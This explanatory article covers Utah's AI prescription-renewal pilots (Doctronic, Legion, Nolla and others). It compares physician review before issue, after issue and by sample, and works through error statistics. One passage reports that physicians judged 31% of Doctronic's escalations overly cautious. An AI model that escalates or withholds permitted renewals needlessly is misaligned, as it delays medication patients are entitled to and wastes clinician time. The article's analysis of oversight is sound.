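# Physician review of AI clinical decisions before issue, after issue and by random sample

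## Three points at which a physician can check an AI decision

In physician review of AI clinical decisions, a licensed physician checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decisions about a patient's care, such as renewing a prescription, starting a treatment or reporting a scan as clear. The physician can review decisions before or after they take effect, and can review all of them or only a random sample. These choices determine how much physician time the system uses and which of its mistakes reach patients.

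The choice among these three kinds of review became a public dispute in the United States in 2026, when Utah let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive particular licensing rules for one company and study the results. Doctronic's system may only renew a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not change the dose or renew controlled substances. Because the task is so narrow, it is a good example for seeing when each kind of review happens.

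### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

For example, suppose a patient is running out of blood-pressure tablets and has no refills left on the prescription. The steps here follow the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although its heading still reads "draft".

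The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph and queries Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the system asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that were due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. An approved renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes (Nolan, 2026,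 *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*).

In pre-issuance review, a physician checks a renewal the AI has approved and can stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. In retrospective review, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy, and a physician checks every decision after it has taken effect. In sampled review, a physician checks only a random share of decisions after they take effect. For Doctronic, that share is 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Utah's pilots use the three in that order. Before review is relaxed, the system must reach an acceptance threshold, which is the result required in one phase to enter the next.

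Cases also reach human clinicians through escalation and hard stops. In an escalation, the AI hands a case to a human clinician, either on its own initiative or because a patient or pharmacist asks. A hard stop is a condition that bars the AI from proceeding and sends the case to a physician. Both work only when the system's rules flag a sign of a problem or the patient or pharmacist notices one. Review is for the remaining renewals, which appeared to have no problems.

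### What a detected error is worth

Suppose the patient has begun to faint because the tablets now lower their blood pressure too much, and the AI renews the prescription anyway. A physician who spots this in pre-issuance review stops the renewal before the patient receives more tablets.

A physician who finds a mistaken prescription in retrospective review has to call the pharmacy to cancel it or, if the patient has already collected the tablets, call the patient. How much this helps depends on the delay and the drug. Prescriptions arrive in under half an hour, so even a same-day reviewer may be too late to prevent the pickup, though the patient would still have most of a 90-day supply left. A week of an unsuitable acne cream usually causes some redness or peeling, but a week of a blood thinner in someone who has started to bleed may cause harm that stopping the drug can't reverse.

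In sampled review, physicians never see most of the errors. A 10% sample leaves nine out of ten wrong renewals unexamined, and if review is monthly, a patient may have finished a 30-day supply before anyone opens the file. The physician should still contact that patient, but the finding is mainly useful for estimating the system's error rate, and it protects later patients only if somebody acts on the estimate.

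### Protecting the patient, testing the system, assigning responsibility

Review before issue best protects the patient whose case is being decided, provided the physician catches the error. Review also has other purposes, and the three kinds of review rank differently for those.

One purpose of review is to test the system. In pre-issuance review, the physician usually sees the AI's recommendation and may rely on it too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong, makes a system look better than it is. One way to measure the problem is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Pre-issuance review also can't show what happens once renewals go to the pharmacy without a physician checking them first, as they later will. Retrospective review covers that situation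 for every case.

Sampled review protects few individual patients, but it takes little enough work to continue for years. Long-term review matters because of drift, a change in a system's error rate over time caused by new patients, new software or new use. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A small, ongoing sample might reveal an error introduced by a later software update, which an intensive review of the system's first few hundred patients cannot do.

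A physician who approves a renewal before issue has made a decision and can answer for it. Responsibility is less clear when review comes after issue. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every refill carries the name of a licensed physician, who approved it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. The Doctronic agreement protects that physician from some professional discipline if their only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The chief executive of Nolla Health, which runs Utah's newer acne pilot, said that each prescription would also carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Patients can still sue, and the name gives them someone to pursue, but it doesn't show that anyone read the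 case.

A physician can also take on responsibility for decisions without protecting the patients, for example by signing a hundred renewals before issue without reading them.

### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and wrong information

In a wrong approval, the AI renews a drug that a well-informed physician would have stopped, changed or withheld until a test result came in. Most concerns about AI prescribing are about this kind of mistake.

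A wrong refusal turns away a request that should have gone through. In the Doctronic pilot, a request refused on clinical grounds goes to a physician, so a wrong refusal usually causes a delay and uses some of the physician time that the system was meant to save. But if the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it offers a technical support email address, and the patient may give up. Going without medication is dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that associates non-adherence, the failure to take medicines as prescribed, with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those deaths are related to renewals, but the danger is why a review programme that looks only at approvals is incomplete. Doctronic has to report physician agreement separately for the requests its system accepts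 and the requests it denies.

If a company loosens its system to approve more requests, wrong refusals fall, but wrong approvals rise unless the system also gets better at telling the cases apart. In Utah, reviewing physicians judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. State officials said overcaution was welcome in a new system and they were in no rush to reduce it.

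Errors in the information the AI collected are hard to see. The system may misread a label, leave out a question or record a patient's mistaken answer, and then reason correctly from bad facts. A physician who reads only the resulting file will find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Reviewers in the Doctronic pilot are supposed to evaluate the accuracy of the medication history, but to do that properly they need a second source, such as a laboratory result, a clinic record or a call to the patient. TechTarget reports that in the pilot's first five months, reviewers judged each recommended renewal on what the AI had gathered and in some cases asked for more. These requests show that reviewers noticed some gaps, but any case in which they noticed nothing was counted as agreement.

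### When physician and AI agree and both are wrong

Metformin, a common diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, is an example of this problem. The kidneys clear metformin, so a physician deciding whether to continue it needs a recent creatinine value, a blood measurement of how well the kidneys are working. The state's memorandum lists creatinine among the information that a clinic's record may contain but a Surescripts fill record does not reliably show.

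A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated over the past year might feel well, tell the AI that their blood tests are up to date, and have collected every refill on time. The AI would approve another refill, and so would a physician who read the same answers and refill history. The pilot would count this as a success, even though last month's creatinine result, stored on a clinic computer that neither consulted, shows that the patient should no longer be taking the drug.

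Concordance is the share of reviewed cases in which the physician agrees with the AI's decision. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of wrong AI decisions that a reviewer recognises as wrong. This case raises concordance and lowers reviewer sensitivity. The reference standard is the best available evidence of the right answer, which here is the creatinine result and for other decisions might be a biopsy or the verdict of an expert panel. Calculating reviewer sensitivity requires a reference standard, because the reviewer's notes don't record the errors that the reviewer missed.

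Concordance and reviewer sensitivity can differ widely. In a hypothetical set of 100 renewals approved by the AI, the reference standard shows that 5 are wrong. One physician objects to only those 5, so concordance is 95% and sensitivity is 100%. A second physician objects to 2 of the wrong renewals and 3 sound ones. Concordance is again 95%, but sensitivity is 40%, and three patients go home with the wrong drug. A third physician approves all 100, so concordance is 100% and sensitivity is zero.

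A second physician's opinion helps less than one might hope. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. The system may judge about as well as a physician, but the result would be the same if everyone worked from the same incomplete file.

### Whether to relax review

The physician bodies want a physician involved in each decision as it is made. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that every refill calls for clinical reassessment and that patients who go without it can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, objects to AI approval of renewals without "contemporaneous physician review" and says that concordance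 does not by itself establish safety. It wants the board to resist autonomous renewal until independently validated evidence shows it to be safe and effective, and even then to keep appropriate physician oversight in place. The American Medical Association's broader policy, announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, treats AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions autonomously. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, has argued that even a small error rate does real harm once a system handles enough patients. Public Citizen (2026), in a group letter to the federation of state medical boards, objected to pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

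Utah's officials reply that review should shrink only as evidence accumulates. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), its answer to the licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still checking every renewal before issue. The staged plan reflects a worry about the supply of physicians. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital system, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If a physician must approve every AI decision, the number of decisions can grow only as fast as the supply of physician hours. Doctronic also says in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction.

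Much of this depends on what the AI is compared with. The licensing board describes a physician who reassesses the patient at each refill. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a covering clinician who works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent laboratory results, and it points out that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. An AI system could easily be worse than the board's physician and better than the office's covering clinician. The office admits that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. It also concedes to its critics that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

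One objection to automatic renewal would apply even if the system never approved a wrong renewal. Physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other things, and automatic renewal could remove that occasion, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum. As a safeguard, Utah caps the number of refills a patient can get for each drug before seeing a clinician, in person or by video.

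## What Utah's agreements with AI companies require

Utah decides how much physician review an AI system needs in a separate contract with each company, called a regulatory mitigation agreement in the Utah Code. Besides waiving rules, an agreement can lower civil fines or give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty. Five companies now have agreements that cover prescriptions or treatment plans: Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness.

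Both the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the head of the agency that regulates the profession must sign an agreement, according to the office's answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ). For these pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The rule stays in place for everyone else, and the office uses evidence from the pilot to decide whether to recommend changing it. Utah had earlier used the scheme for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers and for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

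A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinicians outside the office. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end it early for any reason. The FAQ allows up to two 12-month extensions. Doctronic's contract allows only one, and its first term ended in October 2026.

### Doctronic: 250 patients, or 250 prescriptions per drug group

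Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The list attached to the company's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ranges from vitamin C and laxatives to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache remedy.

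Under the contract, physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it is issued. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is issued. After that, they review 5 to 10% of all renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases each quarter, and examine the system's performance and patient outcomes once a year.

The contract sets no deadline for the retrospective reviews. In an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the state's medical board only that the reviews would come "soon after" the prescription. The letter also described the monthly sample as random, whereas the contract refers to a "structured sampling approach". If the company could choose which cases to sample, it could choose easy ones.

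In January 2026 Becker's, citing Politico, reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and a law firm's summary, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, gave the same figure. These accounts differ from the contract because the state changed the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office gives no date for the change, but the January reports suggest that the new rule was already in use, or at least under discussion, within weeks of the launch. Both accounts leave out the retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients.

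The change makes a large difference to patients on less common drugs. With a single count, blood-pressure and cholesterol tablets could have made up most of the 250 renewals reviewed, and the system might have started sending blood-thinner renewals straight to pharmacies after physicians had checked only a handful. Because each group has its own count, the drugs that patients request least often stay under pre-issuance review the longest.

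It could also multiply the physicians' work. The contract sorts its drugs under at least nine headings, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and women's health. If those are the groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before issue. But the FAQ doesn't define a group or explain whether the 1,000 retrospective reviews now apply to each group. Some headings are broad. Asthma inhalers, ibuprofen and the lupus drug hydroxychloroquine all come under "Inflammation/Pain", so 250 reviews in that group might include very few of any one drug.

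### Legion Health: a pass mark that rises

Legion Health is a psychiatry clinic whose AI system renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Utah signed an agreement with the clinic in the spring of 2026, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported. The system may not change a dose or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics.

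The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement gives the same volumes as Doctronic's contract but counts requests instead of patients. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before issue, and the rate of agreement with the AI must be above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after issue, and the rate must be above 99%. Monthly random samples follow, but the summary gives no percentage for them.

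Legion can have at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and at most 9 in the next 1,000. The stricter limit in the retrospective phase makes sense because, by the time of review, a patient may already be taking a drug that the reviewer would have stopped.

The number of requests physicians review can exceed the number of AI approvals they test, because some requests end in escalation. If the AI escalates 50 of the first 250 requests to a clinician, physicians will have tested only 200 approvals. Legion's system must escalate whenever it detects suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, and whenever the patient asks.

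### Nolla Health: a separate test for dangerous mistakes

Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions as well as renewals. An adult with mild or moderate acne photographs their face from five angles and fills in a medical history, and the system scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Two independent physicians licensed in Utah must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. After that, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, HealthDay reported. They must also review every case in which someone reports an adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

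ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs from this account, giving 500 patients for retrospective review, with daily reviews in that phase and weekly reviews of the later samples. The 500 may be the first 100 patients plus the next 400. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also gives 400, and the state's FAQ supports weekly reviews followed by monthly samples.

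To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% concordance and miss no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The hard stops cover patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment and known reasons to avoid a drug.

The separate rule on hard stops is useful because concordance counts every disagreement equally. Suppose the AI and the physicians disagree about five of the first 100 patients: in four cases the physicians would have preferred a different cream, and in the fifth the AI prescribed for a pregnant woman, whom the rules exclude. Concordance is 95%, which is enough to pass, but the missed hard stop keeps the system under pre-issuance review.

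The 95% figure is not demanding if Nolla's own account is right. The company says clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, ASCO AI in Oncology reported. It's unclear how many cases Nolla needs to leave pre-issuance review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the test runs across "hundreds of cases", but the first phase covers 100 patients, who would reach that number only if many of them received several prescriptions.

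A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach pauses autonomous prescribing in Nolla's pilot and returns the system to full physician review. Nolla must report any of these within 24 hours. Doctronic's contract has no automatic return to full review. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough.

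### August AI and Expect Fitness

August AI's system will renew existing prescriptions for adults with stable chronic conditions. Its list has about 148 drugs and starts with the lower-risk ones, the company told FOX 13. Before approving a renewal, the system checks the request against Surescripts records and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality. Prescribers review renewals before issue at first and after issue in later phases.

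Expect Fitness offers pelvic floor therapy to women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. Its system assigns a diagnosis code from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan. The reviewers are licensed physical therapists rather than physicians.

Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Holland & Knight describes the phases of both agreements but gives no case numbers, and the state's FAQ gives none either. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October 2026.

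| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health | August AI | Expect Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drugs or treatments** | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of non-controlled psychiatric drugs | New prescriptions and renewals of eight acne creams and gels | Renewals of about 148 non-controlled drugs | Pelvic floor exercise plans |
| **Unit counted** | Patients in the contract; now prescriptions per drug group for leaving pre-issuance review | Requests | Patients | Not in the FAQ | Not in the FAQ |
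| **Pre-issuance review** | First 250 | First 250 | First 100, by two physicians | At first; no number in the FAQ | At first, by physical therapists; no number in the FAQ |
| **Retrospective review** | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 | Next 400, weekly | In later phases; no number in the FAQ | Not in the FAQ |
| **Sampled review** | 5–10% monthly | Monthly; no share in the state's summary | At least 10% monthly | Not in the FAQ | Not in the FAQ |
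| **Acceptance threshold** | No number in the contract | Over 98%, then over 99% concordance | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops | No number in the FAQ | No number in the FAQ |
| **Minimum duration of a phase** | None in the contract | None in the state's summary | None in the FAQ | None in the FAQ | None in the FAQ |
| **Who approves the next phase** | The AI office | Not in the state's summary | The AI office | Regulators, in writing | Regulators, in writing |

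### Missing pass marks and unexplained numbers

The published contract for Doctronic, the largest of the prescribing pilots by number of drugs, requires the company to measure before issue the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how closely it agrees with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. It sets no minimum value for any of these measures. The stated aim is "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, which leaves the office to decide what counts as equivalent.

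This conflicts with how the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy generally describes its pilots. The office says that a system ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before review is relaxed, and that its agreements with companies are public so that anyone can see the standard. The office's director can amend Doctronic's safety plan in writing, so a required rate may exist outside the signed contract. The revised rule of 250 prescriptions per group doesn't set one, because it specifies how many cases physicians must review but not how many mistakes are allowed.

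The Doctronic contract, the FAQ and the Legion summary don't explain why physicians should review 250 cases first and 1,000 next, or why Doctronic's later sample should be 5 to 10%. Legion has the same 250 and 1,000 as Doctronic, although its drugs treat a much narrower set of conditions. That suggests the state reused a template instead of calculating each number from the error rate it wanted to rule out, though officials may have had unpublished reasons.

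The lack of a minimum duration could also weaken the test. A busy company could finish 250 reviews in a few weeks, before its first patients had used up a 90-day supply and before some side effects had time to appear. The physicians would have judged whether each renewal looked right at the time, with little chance to learn how the patient fared afterward. Although the contract did not require a slower pace, Doctronic was still under pre-issuance review after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

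### What reviewers have to assess

In both pre-issuance and retrospective review, Doctronic's reviewers must judge four aspects of every decision:

- whether the renewal is clinically appropriate
- whether the AI took an accurate medication history
- whether it screened effectively for drug interactions
- how well it assessed symptoms and reasoned about the case

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doesn't repeat this list in the contract's terms for sampled review.

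A concordance rate loses much of this detail. Suppose the AI doesn't ask about a newly prescribed medicine, and the physician finds that the new medicine is safe to take with the one being renewed. The physician agrees with the renewal, so the case counts as a success, even though the same omission could injure another patient. The contract doesn't require Doctronic to report separate scores for history-taking or interaction screening. The office would learn of the weakness only if the physicians mentioned it in their general observations, which the company must include in its monthly report.

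When a reviewer disagrees with the AI, the case gets a further review and a risk score, which helps to distinguish minor disagreements from dangerous renewals. In its letter to the medical board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing described the scoring method as an established academic procedure.

The contract requires licensed physicians but doesn't require them to be independent of Doctronic, and it refers elsewhere to the company's "in-house" physicians. It also doesn't require reviewers to reach their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A physician on the company's payroll may know that each disagreement with the AI could delay the next phase. Utah has since added outside validation of the data Doctronic reports, according to the state's slides for the medical board. In Nolla's pilot, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, which addresses the conflict of interest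 more directly.

Doctronic has also promised to have a language model grade every patient interaction for quality and safety. This check would still cover every case after physicians move to reviewing only a sample. It might detect that the AI skipped a question, but probably not that a patient gave a mistaken answer.

### When patients and pharmacists can call in a physician

Patients keep the right to a human decision after physicians stop checking every case. Doctronic must offer human review at any point in a renewal and show the option throughout its website. Legion's patients can ask for human review at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. Nolla's patients can request a free video or phone consultation with a physician at any hour without giving a reason.

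Pharmacists can refer any of Doctronic's AI-generated renewals to one of the company's Utah-licensed physicians. Each prescribing company must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. The original prescriber, who may know the patient much better, isn't automatically consulted, but the company can pass on that doctor's details if the pharmacist asks.

Doctronic doesn't have to track how often patients and pharmacists escalate until retrospective review begins. Earlier figures would have made a useful baseline. If pharmacists questioned 1% of renewals while physicians were checking them first and 3% after those checks ended, the increase might come from errors that the physicians had been stopping.

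The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. Doctronic's contract fits that principle poorly, because one of the benchmarks for the first phase is the share of requests the AI approves. Without a target value, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher approval rate counts in Doctronic's favour.

### The physician whose name is on the prescription

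In the Doctronic contract, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against the physician named as prescriber, on two conditions. The physician must have no other role in the renewal and must not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider.

These conditions suit the later phases, when a physician's name may appear on many renewals the physician never reads, but they fit pre-issuance review poorly. A physician who reads a file and approves the renewal has arguably done more than lend a name, and one who phones the patient to ask about dizziness clearly fails the second condition. On a plain reading, the relief therefore protects physicians who do the least to review a renewal.

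This is sensible because a physician who examines a case is practising medicine in the ordinary way and has less need of an exemption, while one who puts their name to a stranger's prescription without looking at it might otherwise face discipline. But the arrangement gives the named prescriber no legal incentive to look at a case that the contract doesn't require anyone to review.

The state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as unchanged by the agreements, which is more reassuring than the contract. Holland & Knight make a narrower claim about the three agreements announced in October 2026, that the professional standard of care stays the same although the state gives up enforcing specified conduct rules for the service described. So a physician could fall short of the standard, escape action by the licensing division, and still lose a malpractice case over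 the same prescription.

The relief also covers the AI system. Utah's telehealth law ordinarily requires a provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, but Doctronic's contract excuses the AI from that duty. The company must still log every decision for its own physicians to review, though the patient's regular doctor may have no record to read. The state later listed better links to electronic health records among its improvements to the pilot, and August AI's agreement also provides for them.

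### Liability after a harmful prescription

Doctronic's contract preserves every legal remedy for people the AI harms, and the company must cover the state agencies' losses if someone brings a claim against them. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is worded more narrowly. It expressly preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", although the company remains subject to every law that the agreement doesn't waive.

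The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of service. They must also either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds for claims. Doctronic's signed contract contains no insurance clause, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company obtained an insurance policy that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

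These protections make it more likely that a patient who wins a case can collect damages. They don't settle how a court would divide blame among the company that built the system, the physician who reviewed the case and the physician named on the prescription, if the two physicians are different people. Doctronic's contract doesn't say how blame would be divided either.

Utah also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the questions of whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and whether federal law allows an AI tool to prescribe. When Doctronic's pilot began, the FDA took no position on it and said the matter was outside its purview.

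## What each kind of review can detect, in numbers

Utah's agreements don't explain why physicians should check 250 cases before issue and 1,000 afterwards, but basic probability shows what reviews on that scale can detect. On average, reviewers will find *n* × *e* × *s* errors, where *n* is the number of decisions reviewed, *e* is the error rate (the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong) and *s* is the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of those errors they notice). If a system is wrong 1% of the time and physicians notice 60% of its errors, 1,000 reviews should find about 6.

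### Ten thousand renewals under each kind of review

In this hypothetical example, an AI system approves 10,000 renewals, and 100 of them are wrong. In every kind of review, physicians notice 60% of the wrong approvals they review and spend three minutes on each file. When they find a mistake after issue, they can still correct it in time in half the cases.

| | Pre-issuance review | Retrospective review | Sampled review (10%) |
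|---|---|---|---|
| **Renewals reviewed** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong renewals among them** | 100 | 100 | about 10 |
| **Errors found** | 60 | 60 | about 6 |
| **Errors stopped or corrected in time** | 60 | 30 | about 3 |
| **Errors neither stopped nor corrected in time** | 40 | 70 | about 97 |
| **Physician hours** | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| **Hours per error stopped or corrected** | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

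Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one physician. Retrospective review takes as long as pre-issuance review and protects half as many patients, but the 9,900 patients with sound renewals don't have to wait for a physician. Moving from retrospective review to a 10% sample saves 450 hours and leaves another 27 mistakes uncorrected. Each corrected error still takes 16.7 hours of review, so sampling saves time only because physicians review fewer renewals.

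The gap between pre-issuance and retrospective review depends on the drug. If physicians could correct 90% of errors found after issue, as they might with a mild acne cream, retrospective review would protect 54 patients and pre-issuance review would protect 60, so the delay that pre-issuance review causes for everyone else might not be worth it. If they could correct only 10%, as they might with a blood thinner, retrospective review would protect 6 patients and pre-issuance review would still protect 60.

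The number of patients protected also depends on whether physicians are equally alert in both kinds of review. If 100 patients were each affected by one error, and half of the errors found after issue could still be corrected, then both kinds of review would protect 30 patients if automation bias cut physicians' sensitivity to 30% before issue while it stayed at 60% afterwards. Review before issue protects more patients only if its sensitivity is higher than the sensitivity of review after issue multiplied by the share of errors found after issue that physicians can still correct.

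The table leaves out false alarms. Suppose physicians also object to 2% of the sound renewals, which is 198 of the 9,900. They would raise 258 objections, and only 60 (23%) would concern a real error. In pre-issuance review, each of the other 198 would delay a drug the patient should have. In retrospective review, a physician might interrupt a treatment that was working.

Doctronic's schedule uses all three kinds of review. Across the same 10,000 renewals, counting one per patient, reviewing the first 250 before issue stops 1.5 errors on average. Reviewing the next 1,000 after issue corrects 3, and reviewing a 10% sample of the remaining 8,750 corrects between 2 and 3. In total, physicians spend about 106 hours and protect about 7 of the 100 patients with wrong renewals.

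The schedule makes more sense as a safety test than as a way to catch individual mistakes, at which it does poorly. Officials can use the first 1,250 cases to judge whether the system is safe enough to run with little supervision. The test's value depends on what they can conclude from those cases.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose for now that physicians never miss an error. If they check 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes go 250 cases without one.

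If a system gets a fraction *e* of renewals wrong, the chance that all *n* renewals are sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The chance of 250 sound renewals in a row is about 8% for a system that is wrong 1% of the time (0.99²⁵⁰) and about 0.6% for one that is wrong 2% of the time. A clean record over 250 renewals is therefore fairly strong evidence against a 2% error rate but weaker evidence against 1%.

Statisticians usually put the dividing line at the error rate for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

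(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*. So the dividing line is

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) sets out the rule of three: when a review finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. Finding no errors in 100 cases, the size of Nolla's first phase, therefore rules out only error rates above about 3%. The limit falls to about 1.2% with 250 cases and about 0.3% with 1,000.

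In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or serious complication. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They concluded that it was premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation the method of choice based on one series.

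Doctronic's proposal contains a similar claim. According to the contract published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits found no clinical hallucinations (statements an AI makes up). By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 visits.

Rare errors are the hardest to find. If a system makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the chance that it occurs at least once in the first 250 is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or 22%. In 1,000 renewals the chance is 63%. A service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make the mistake about 100 times, but the first phase would probably end without one.

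The *n* in the formula also has to be the number of cases that test the error in question, which can be much smaller than the number reviewed:

- Wrong approvals can occur only among approvals. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, as TechTarget reported. At that rate, 250 requests contain 180 approvals, and a clean record rules out wrong-approval rates above 1.7% instead of 1.2%.
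- A rule of 250 prescriptions per drug group doesn't mean 250 of each drug. If a blood thinner accounts for 10 of the cardiovascular renewals and all 10 are sound, the system could still be wrong about that drug 26% of the time. (The rule of three gives 30%, because the approximation is poor when *n* is below about 30.)
- Prescriptions for the same patient aren't independent. If every patient renews two drugs at once, 250 prescriptions come from 125 medical histories, and a clean record rules out only history-taking failures above 2.4%.

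Some statisticians think the rule of three is the wrong tool. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for starting with an informative prior, a probability distribution based on what people already know about the error rate, and updating it as cases come in. The paper warns that cautious upper limits can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, if Utah used the 1.2% limit from 250 clean reviews to predict the number of wrong renewals among the next 100,000, it would get 1,200, a bad forecast because it is close to the worst case that fits the data.

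Priors meant to add no information can also give different forecasts, as noted in the paper. Treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the reviews gives a forecast of about 400 wrong renewals. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 200.

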